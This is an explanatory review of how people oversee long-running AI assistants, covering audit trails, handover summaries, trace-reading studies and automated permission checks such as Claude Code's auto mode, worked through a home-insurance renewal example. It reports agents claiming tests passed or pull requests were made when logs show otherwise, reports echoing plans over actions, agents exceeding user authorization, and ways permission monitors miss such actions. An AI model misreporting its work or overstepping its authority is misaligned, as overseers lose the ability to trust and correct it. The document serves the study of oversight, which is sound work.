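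In *Calm Agent*, a position paper from November 2026, Jin, Fu and colleagues start from the user's limited attention. A task may run for hours while the user gives it a few seconds at a time. They want users to be able to delegate a new or revised goal, adjust a setting or check the current state whenever they return. A returning user should see what has happened, what they can do next and whether the assistant needs anything, without reading the whole history. If the assistant doesn't know the current state, the display should make that clear.

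Jin and colleagues' desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. They demonstrate it with music, clocks, share prices and the popularity of a software project, but have not tested it with users. For these tasks, users can learn most of what they want to know at a glance. For the insurance, a label reading "active" would be true but omit the flood cover. An informative return would have to show what changed since last year.

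They also discuss when the assistant should interrupt. A question that can wait should stay available without interrupting the user, while an urgent decision needs a stronger signal. Grouping questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one, a problem they do not solve.

### A schedule for the household

These proposals can be combined into a schedule for the household with the flood cover. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

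| When | What the assistant shows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once, before it acts | Any loss of insurance cover; a large payment to a new recipient; a decision due before the next weekly list | Waiting could make the mistake expensive or permanent |
| Weekly | Contracts that expire within six weeks; new contracts, with the original documents; one routine item chosen at random | The user can still change the outcome |
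| Never, unless the user asks | Regular bills close to their usual amount; confirmations of bookings the user requested | Mistakes are small, or somebody else is likely to complain |

The inspection formula might allow gaps longer than a week for a reliable assistant, but cancellation periods limit how long those gaps can be. If the insurer lets customers cancel within 14 days, a weekly list shows the household the new policy while they can still cancel it.

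Suppose last year's policy cost $1,000. Six weeks before it expires, the assistant uses the weekly list to show which losses the policy covers and ask whether the household can do without cover for any of them. If the user changes nothing, all of them stay covered. The assistant then finds that the same cover will cost $1,080, while a policy without flood cover costs $960. Because the cheaper policy would reduce the cover, the assistant immediately asks the user which one to buy and shows both prices. With the flood risk assumed earlier, the user would save $120 by giving up protection worth about $400 a year.

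Once a year, the user also compares two policies without the assistant's recommendation, which serves the same purpose as the ten minutes at the engine gauges.

One objection is that 52 lists a year will become as routine as the permission prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always approve. Someone who has read 30 harmless lists will probably skim the next one. An occasional obvious mistake may not keep them alert for long, since its effect on the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to fade quickly.

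Sending fewer requests would help, but the choice of which to keep should depend on the possible harm. If the assistant stops asking about anything the user has approved ten times in a row, it will also stop asking about rare dangers that have not yet occurred. It need not ask about a bill that is wrong by $3, even if the user often corrects such bills, but it should keep asking about reductions in insurance cover, even if the user has never objected to one.

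The schedule can also make inattention less harmful. The first question's default is to keep every kind of cover, so a user who clicks through without reading keeps the flood insurance. Similarly, if nobody answers the urgent question, the assistant should renew the existing cover at the higher price. The household may then overpay by $120, but it will stay insured.

This default protects only what the household already has. It won't warn a user that the insured value of the house is out of date, or that the family has moved to the fourth floor and no longer needs flood cover. It also fails if the assistant misreads the new policy as still covering floods, because it then won't find a reduction to ask about. The weekly list should therefore include the insurer's summary of the new policy next to last year's, whether or not the assistant has found a difference.

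## Tests of audit trails

A weekly list can prompt a user to open the new insurance policy. If something in the policy looks wrong, the user needs to find out what the assistant did and why, perhaps months after the purchase. The user can learn this from an audit trail if the system recorded the right information and the user can find it among thousands of entries.

### What a log entry must hold

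For the renewal without flood cover, a useful log entry would have six parts.

| Part of the entry | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Accepted a renewal offer | The assistant did something the user never wanted |
| Target | Insurer, product name and policy number | It renewed the wrong policy |
| Time | September 3, 10:42 a.m. | The old cover had already ended |
| Authority | Standing instruction to renew at a good price | It went beyond its instructions |
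| Result | The insurer's confirmation and the new policy document | The terms changed |
| Evidence used | Price table from a comparison website | It never read the exclusions |

The first four parts would look much the same for a good renewal, because the assistant had permission and acted on time. The silent error shows only in the result and the evidence. The result has to include the insurer's own document, because "renewal successful" would be true of either policy.

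*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running assistant with a log of this general kind. The system records every call to the AI model, tool use, safety decision and job passed to a helper program. In normal operation it never changes or deletes entries, so a reader can trace a decision back to its origin. With a single user, it produced 24,035 entries in 23 days, or about 1,000 a day, which is more than anyone will read. Brady did not test whether people could find mistakes in them.

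### The log and the assistant's commentary

The software around an assistant can log each time the assistant uses a tool. The assistant itself writes the plan, the remarks along the way and the final report, and the report covers only a small part of the work. The trace on a user's screen often mixes the two kinds of record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' reports with their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to add its changes to a project), but the log contained no such action.

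A claim without a matching entry is not necessarily false. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. For example, "The house is still fully insured" would need a link to a comparison of the two policies' exclusions, not just to the payment.

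### Three studies of people reading traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and shows its progress in text and screenshots.

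In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to order a pizza, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's text listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

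The next study compared three shorter views of an agent's finished work. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could still open the full trace.

| View | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
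| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification view but also took longest with it. But each view was tested on its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the mistakes in the specification view's tasks may have been easier to catch.

The last study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new view that added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant steps. Half of the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

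g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new view and 271 with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation. Multiplying by a correction slightly below 1 for small samples gives an effect size of −0.65, where the minus sign means that participants were faster with the new view. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

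| Measure | Ordinary trace | New view | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | About 0 to 1.88 |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new view, compared with 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that the two additional correct judgments came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. They identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either view. The new view thus seems to have saved time without helping participants catch more wrong answers.

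Twelve people are too few to establish whether such a view helps. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the view is useless. The interval for time includes zero, and that comparison covers only the errors people found, which may have involved different people and tasks in each condition. The rise in confidence is based on only 11 missed errors per display, too few to estimate the size of the effect well, but it is a good reason to test for false confidence in a larger study.

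The design of the view could explain the false confidence. The researchers gave a green check mark to every requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong, and they suspect that these marks made participants more confident. A user who sees "suitable cover ✓" could easily mistake the assistant's opinion for the result of a check.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

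### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants in the comparison of three views accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest detection rate.

A sensible process makes a right answer more likely, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right if most wrong answers also come from sensible processes. Suppose 70 percent of an assistant's answers are right, and the steps look sensible for 95 percent of the right answers and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps then raises the probability that an answer is right from 70 percent to only about 72 percent.

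*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer with a sensible process. An agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It went to the right website, switched on the student filter and sorted the results by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A summary such as "searched by location, filtered and sorted" would be accurate but would hide the mistake.

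Reviewing the process still helps when a step is missing. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. In the insurance case, a reader could notice that no step compared the exclusions, but only if they expected that comparison.

### Sources the assistant never consulted

A log has no entry for a website the assistant didn't visit. If the assistant collected quotes from five insurers, a user can check all five and still not learn that a sixth offered flood cover at the same price. Participants in the controlled study worried about this. One said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

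Links to evidence may narrow a user's view, because they lead to the pages the assistant chose. One participant complained that citations lead people to follow the agent when other sources might contradict it. To find what the assistant left out, the user needs a list from another source, such as last year's quotes or an independent comparison website.

A complete log can confirm that the assistant didn't do something, once somebody thinks to check. If no entry shows the assistant opening the exclusions, it probably didn't read them. But the log has to cover every way the assistant could have opened the document. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, warn that the hooks they use to record a coding agent's actions may miss some tools, so they also keep a copy of the full session transcript.

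Designers can make some omissions visible by showing what the assistant looked for but didn't find. Participants liked the specification view partly for this reason. It would have helped with the aquarium, because a user can act on "youth price not found" much more easily than on an estimate included in a total.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Several research groups have built tools that let a reader jump from a claim to the evidence behind it. LEDGER arranges an agent's session as a graph that links claims to the files, actions and checks that support them. In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a programming library and reported that its tests had passed. The graph showed that an early test run covered the main function and a later one covered a repair the agent had made in between.

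Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions but did not test it with users. It also uses an AI model to match claims to the records that support them, and those matches can be wrong. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, a model doing a similar job found support for 66 of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs found it for only 36. Simple matching rules could not place these claims, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary ones. Still, an automatic link may make a claim look better supported than it is.

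Other tools make the links harder to fake. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a system that gives each claim a receipt. The receipt contains a quotation, its position in the record and a hash, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the record. A receipt can show that a quotation is authentic but not that it supports the claim, so the household's line about the lower premium would still have had a valid one.

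In *TRACER* (2026), an agent names the tool result that supports each sentence as it writes. Training agents to do this made their answers better and easier to trace in benchmark tests, but benchmarks cannot show whether readers notice more mistakes.

Researchers have tested three other tools with people. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight participants answered questions about an agent's work 38 percent faster with its display than with an ordinary dashboard, and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent. The questions tested whether people understood what the agent had done. That understanding may help them find errors, but finding errors is a different skill.

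HANSEL aims to reduce how much of a trace users have to read. In 96 finished web tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the agents' steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their tool uses an AI model to select the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. The model found 86 percent of the pages that human readers had marked as relevant, so a user who looks only at its selection will sometimes miss evidence.

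Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display. When they answered correctly, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82 percent with HANSEL and 75 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest test, in *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. Ninety-two students judged answers with and without the highlights. Overall accuracy was 65 percent without them and 77 percent with them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gain may have come from seeing any evidence at all, since 15 percent of participants said that without the highlights they couldn't confirm what the agent had done.

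The highlights saved no time on wrong answers (77 seconds with them, 76 without). The published times may be unreliable, though, because the overall averages are lower than the averages for either of the two kinds of task they combine.

The tests of error-finding can be compared by how often participants handled a wrong answer correctly.

| Test | Participants | Ordinary display | Display with linked evidence |
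|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled study | 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 61% | 68% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 92 | 60% | 70% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' participants had to supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Linked evidence probably helps somewhat, but people still failed on at least three in ten wrong answers, even though they had been asked to check and half of the answers were wrong.

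### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI embedded in certain regulated products and, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after its sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't specify the six parts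 of the insurance entry for other systems.

Organizations that use high-risk systems have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, they must provide competent human oversight, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months. A longer period may be appropriate for some purposes, such as home insurance, where six months would be too short because the record of one renewal could be deleted before the next.

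These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated July 8, 2026, amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed fields and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By that month, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

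*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors will not be enough for work that people and AI systems share. It proposes that the records also show when authority passes between the person and the AI, when a person checks the work and who makes the final decision. Article 12 does not clearly require this except for biometric identification, but such records would help a later reader tell whether a person had approved a decision or merely received it.

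Private users have no such duties, so a household would gain little directly from these rules. A company that offers the assistant could still keep such logs voluntarily and let its customers search them.

Even where the duties apply, keeping records does not ensure that anyone reads them. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have rules for retaining records but often cannot show that anyone knows how to retrieve a particular AI system's logs. Anthropic had the log of its model's false police tip but took 72 days to discover the tip.

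## Tests of handover summaries

Few users will search a full log, but many will read a one-page summary of what their assistant has done. The summary has to be short, so whoever writes it decides what to leave out. Much of the evidence on how to write handover summaries comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to a colleague at the end of each shift and a misunderstanding can injure someone.

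### The I-PASS program in hospitals

I-PASS is a format for these handovers, named for the initials of its five parts. *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes them.

| Part | In the hospital | For the home insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who might get worse | The cover has changed and needs a decision |
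| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the treatment plan | The old policy ended and the assistant bought a new one |
| Action list | Open tasks, with deadlines and the person responsible | The user must accept or cancel the new policy by September 17 |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen and what to do then | If the river rises before then, the household has no flood cover |
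| Synthesis by receiver | The arriving doctor summarizes what they heard, asks questions and restates the tasks | The user says which losses the policy covers |

In the fifth part, the colleague restates the plan, because the departing doctor can't tell from a nod whether the colleague has understood it. If the colleague leaves out a blood test due at midnight, the departing doctor will hear the omission and can correct it before going home. Restating the plan also forces the colleague to think about it. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment suggests that people stop doing this when a machine decides for them.

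In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards in nine North American hospitals. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched the patients' records, and two doctors classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

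| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed the patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no error caused | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and harmful errors by 30 percent, while handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4). The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have improved at the same time. But harm not caused by errors hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier.

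The results also varied between hospitals. In one, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall drop would be about 17 percent. In three of the nine, errors did not fall significantly, even though doctors there also gave more complete handovers.

Besides the five headings, the doctors' program included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, feedback from senior doctors who watched the handovers, and a poster campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which elements mattered most. An AI company that arranged its assistant's reports under the same headings would copy only a small part of what they tested.

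### Later evaluations

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes extending the program to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. The share of handovers with a very good or excellent restatement by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 percent. Young doctors reported 47 percent fewer cases of a bad handover harming a patient.

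This evidence is weaker than the 2014 counts. The doctors who reported the harm and the observers who rated the handovers knew that the program had started, and the doctors returned only 59 percent of their surveys. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handovers, but they designed the study before the company existed, and separate statisticians analyzed the data.

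AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of research up to mid-2024, concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces medical errors and harm. It notes that almost all the favorable evidence comes from the program's developers, and that neither of the two randomized trials found a significant benefit for patients.

One of those trials was in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Staff followed the format much more closely after the training, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 cases per 1,000 patient days both with and without the training. The margin of error allows for anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about a third. In the other trial, which PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* summarizes, intensive care staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but their patients did not leave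 the unit sooner or spend less time on ventilators.

AHRQ suggests that measures such as length of stay may be too crude to reveal a benefit. That is plausible for the second trial but does not explain the Argentine result, because the researchers there counted preventable harm directly. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) also reports that surgeons kept to the format for 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Training can evidently make handovers more complete, but whether patients benefit is less certain.

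Even the favorable studies measure how many errors happen on the ward, not whether a reader notices mistakes in someone else's work. The arriving doctor could make or prevent most of those errors after the handover. That doctor also knows medicine and can examine the patient, whereas a user who delegates fully may have only the summary.

The restatement seems the most promising part to borrow. An assistant could ask which losses the new policy covers. If the user wrongly answers "fire, theft, storms and floods," the assistant can point out the mistake only if it has read the policy. None of these studies tried this with an AI system.

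### What coding agents leave out of their reports

AI agents usually write their own handover summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that these reports mention about one action in eleven comes from 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions)

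Suppose the household's assistant takes ten actions to renew the home insurance. It opens last year's policy, looks at six price comparisons, accepts an offer, pays, and files the new policy. It then reports, "Home insurance renewed, premium down 4 percent." The first claim refers to accepting the offer and the second to one of the price comparisons, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Adding "new policy filed" would lower it to 0.7 without helping the user much. The user most needs to be told "exclusions not compared," but adding that would leave omission at 0.8 because the log contains no such action.

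A high omission score does not necessarily mean a report is faulty. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so even a report whose claims all matched different actions would score 0.93. The average was 0.91. A report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log, and an assistant can leave out a step if knowing about it would not change what the user does next. For example, it can leave out that it opened a price comparison, but not that it skipped the exclusions. Because the measure counts every action equally, it can't show how many reports left out something important.

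The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave an AI model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. The lists averaged 0.20 on F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that the list includes. Brevity again explains much of the result, since four correct entries for a log of 59 actions would score only 0.13. A human reader who knows how programmers work might also infer steps that the model was told not to guess.

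The study does show that a report that leaves out many actions is not a warning sign. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions omitted from the reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. About 5 percent of the agents' claims reported what they had not done, so at most one report in five contained such a claim.

### Reports that resemble the plan

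Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report describes the work as the agent planned it or as the agent did it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, then calculated

repair = (share of the report's steps found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Repair is the share of a report's steps that fit the plan minus the share that fit the log. If a report has four steps, and three fit the plan but only two fit the log, repair is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The median was exactly zero, so reports in general did not favor the plan. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to favor the plan over the log (a correlation of 0.55).

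Part of this correlation follows from the definition. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so repair can't be above zero. If the agent departs from the plan, repair can be positive, but the definition doesn't require it to be. It usually was positive in the sessions with the largest departures.

This matters to users who treat the plan as an account of the work. Suppose the assistant plans to compare price and cover, compares only prices, and reports that it "compared the offers and renewed." Because the report agrees with the plan, a user who remembers the plan may think the assistant followed it. But the assistant wrote both the plan and the report, and only the log shows what it compared.

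The researchers draw no conclusion about how many claims were false, because the AI model that judged many of them was too lenient. It agreed with a human reader only 56 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The leniency is less of a problem for the omission figure, because a lenient judge makes a report look more complete than it is. Users' complaints about false reports don't provide an overall rate either.

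All of these sessions were coding work, and 83 percent used Claude Code. An assistant that manages a household may report differently.

### Returning to an agent after other work

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries on people who were busy with another task. Thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to put two random errors into each column of 16 scores. Participants earned three points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one, so they had a strong reason to check.

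Each participant used each of three displays for two eight-minute sessions. The first showed the agent's messages in an ordinary chat. The second added one-sentence updates in a small window that stayed visible while participants did arithmetic. The third, Sidekick, added a picture of the agent's screen and a color to that window. When the participant returned, Sidekick also summarized the agent's work in speech or text and replayed the main actions.

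| Display | Errors in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 78.9 | 148.3 |
| Chat and text updates | 2.32 | 68.9 | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 | 162.6 |

Sidekick users had significantly fewer errors than users of either text display and did about equally well at arithmetic. They did not check on the agent significantly more often or for significantly longer. Each wrong score they corrected earned 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors account for nearly all of Sidekick's lead over the chat on the spreadsheet. Sidekick's lead in total score was significant over the text updates but not over the chat (p = 0.079).

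The text updates did not help and may have made people less careful. The window's color never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine." A monthly summary that always looks the same could have a similar effect.

Chang and colleagues tested all of Sidekick's features together, so their experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the summary on return. Sidekick also had an AI model that compared the screen before and after each action, changed the window's color after several failed actions in a row, and paused the agent after more than eight. While participants watched, Sidekick read the agent's reasoning aloud and marked its clicks on the screen.

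Twenty-one participants said the colors helped them see how the agent was doing. But the window turned yellow only after more than three consecutive failures, and the planted errors were isolated wrong scores, which probably wouldn't have triggered it. People may have used the colors to notice when the agent was stuck and the replay to find wrong scores. One participant said they usually checked the cell the agent had just filled in. To separate the effects of the colors and the summary, researchers would need to give some people only the colors and others only the summary.

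Sidekick's users also returned within minutes and could compare each score with a reference table. A user who returns to an insurance policy after a year has more to remember and may have nothing to compare it with.

### A summary for the insurance renewal

Suppose the user has told the assistant to keep the existing cover, but it buys the cheaper policy anyway and notices while filing the documents that the new policy lacks flood cover. Its summary could begin with what the user most needs to know. Nobody has tested this summary as a whole, and the evidence is stronger for some of its features than for others.

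| Feature | Text in the summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from instructions | The new home policy excludes flood damage. Last year's policy covered it, and you asked to keep the same cover. | Untested alone. I-PASS also begins with urgency. |
| Assumptions | Rebuilding the house would still cost $400,000, as in last year's policy. | Mixed results in the two trace studies that tested it. |
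| Undone items | No quote yet for a policy that includes floods. | Indirect. I-PASS has a list of open tasks. |
| Acts that are hard to reverse | $960 paid on September 3. You can cancel until September 17. | Untested. |
| Routine work, in one line | 14 bills paid at their usual amounts. | Untested. |
| Links to the evidence | The flood clauses in the old and new policies. | Some direct support from the test of highlighted evidence on web pages. |
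| A question to the user | Which losses should this policy cover? | Indirect. I-PASS has the receiver restate the message. |

The first line appears only if the assistant knows that it has departed from its instructions. In the original example it looked only at prices, so it would not have noticed a departure to report. The user would then need a warning in the line about undone items, such as "exclusions not compared." Coding agents rarely volunteer such statements, so the surrounding software could add this one whenever the log has no record of the assistant opening both policies.

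In most months the assistant will have no departures to report. If it writes only "no departures from your instructions," the user could become overconfident, as may have happened with the green check marks in the trace experiment. The assistant could instead write "Exclusions compared in both policies, no difference found," with links to the two documents, which is nearly as short and shows the user what it checked.

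## Comparisons of human and automated checking

Even with a good summary, the user still has to notice any mistakes. Some AI companies now think an automatic check should do this instead, at least for most of what an assistant does. The check would review the assistant's actions as they happen and involve the user only occasionally.

OpenAI's researchers argue mainly that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). By April 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could either approve actions frequently or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may leave its sandbox, the closed-off area where it can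 act freely.

Anthropic has also measured how well people do when they approve actions themselves.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

In the trial Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

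The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, blocked 89 percent. This table combines those rates with Anthropic's figures for how often each caught what the other missed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

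Adding a tester to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers blocked 5 percent of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not change. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it appeared after a set time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been overrepresented in the late group. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

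The 13.6 percent figure is probably too low for people working on their own projects. A tester has little reason to worry about a database in a test environment and may not know what it contains. Someone whose database holds real customers' orders has more to lose and knows more about it. The trial can't show how much difference this makes.

The test also counted only missed dangers, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent despite being useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day, and it can often find another way to continue without asking the user.

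### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point harm scale, deleting rows from a production database counts as a 7.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained unrequested harm of at least that severity, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

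These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have worked on less risky projects or given clearer instructions. Many users of manual approval had also approved broad groups of commands in advance, so the harmful command may never have produced a prompt in some of their sessions. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these advance approvals.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not publish how often it flagged each kind of session, so the risk per session is hard to calculate. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because they ran longer, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, compared with 6.3).

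Despite these weaknesses, the trial and the session data together make it likely that the check stops more dangerous commands than a typical user does. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts this on his blog, but points out that the check missed 11 percent of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to data and tools that could cause harm.

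Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although people in the trial caught at best one dangerous command in six. The trial tested only permission prompts, which appear in the middle of other work. The advice makes sense if people do much better when they sit down to review one important change. This is plausible, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts.

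### Permission the user never gave

Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those edits later. It would therefore miss the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, such as ignored refunds. OpenAI describes a similar limit for Auto-review, which evaluates only requests to cross a boundary.

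The check also misjudges some actions it covers. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it allowed 17 percent of them. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The set contained only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

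In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the household's instruction to renew the insurance at a good price allows the assistant to buy a policy, but not to give up flood cover.

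A check built like auto mode would probably have approved that renewal. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to influence the check into a bad decision, and the documents because they could contain an attacker's instructions. For the renewal, the check would therefore receive "renew at a good price" and a command to accept an offer, but not the document containing the flood exclusion.

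*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested whether more information improves the permission checks from three coding agents. Across the models tested, the checks let through 58 percent of unauthorized actions overall with the usual information, 62 percent when the results of the agent's earlier actions were added, and 59 percent when details about the target were added. Stating explicitly what the user had authorized helped much more.

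| Product | Unauthorized actions tested | Missed without the statement | Missed with it | Authorized actions wrongly blocked, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
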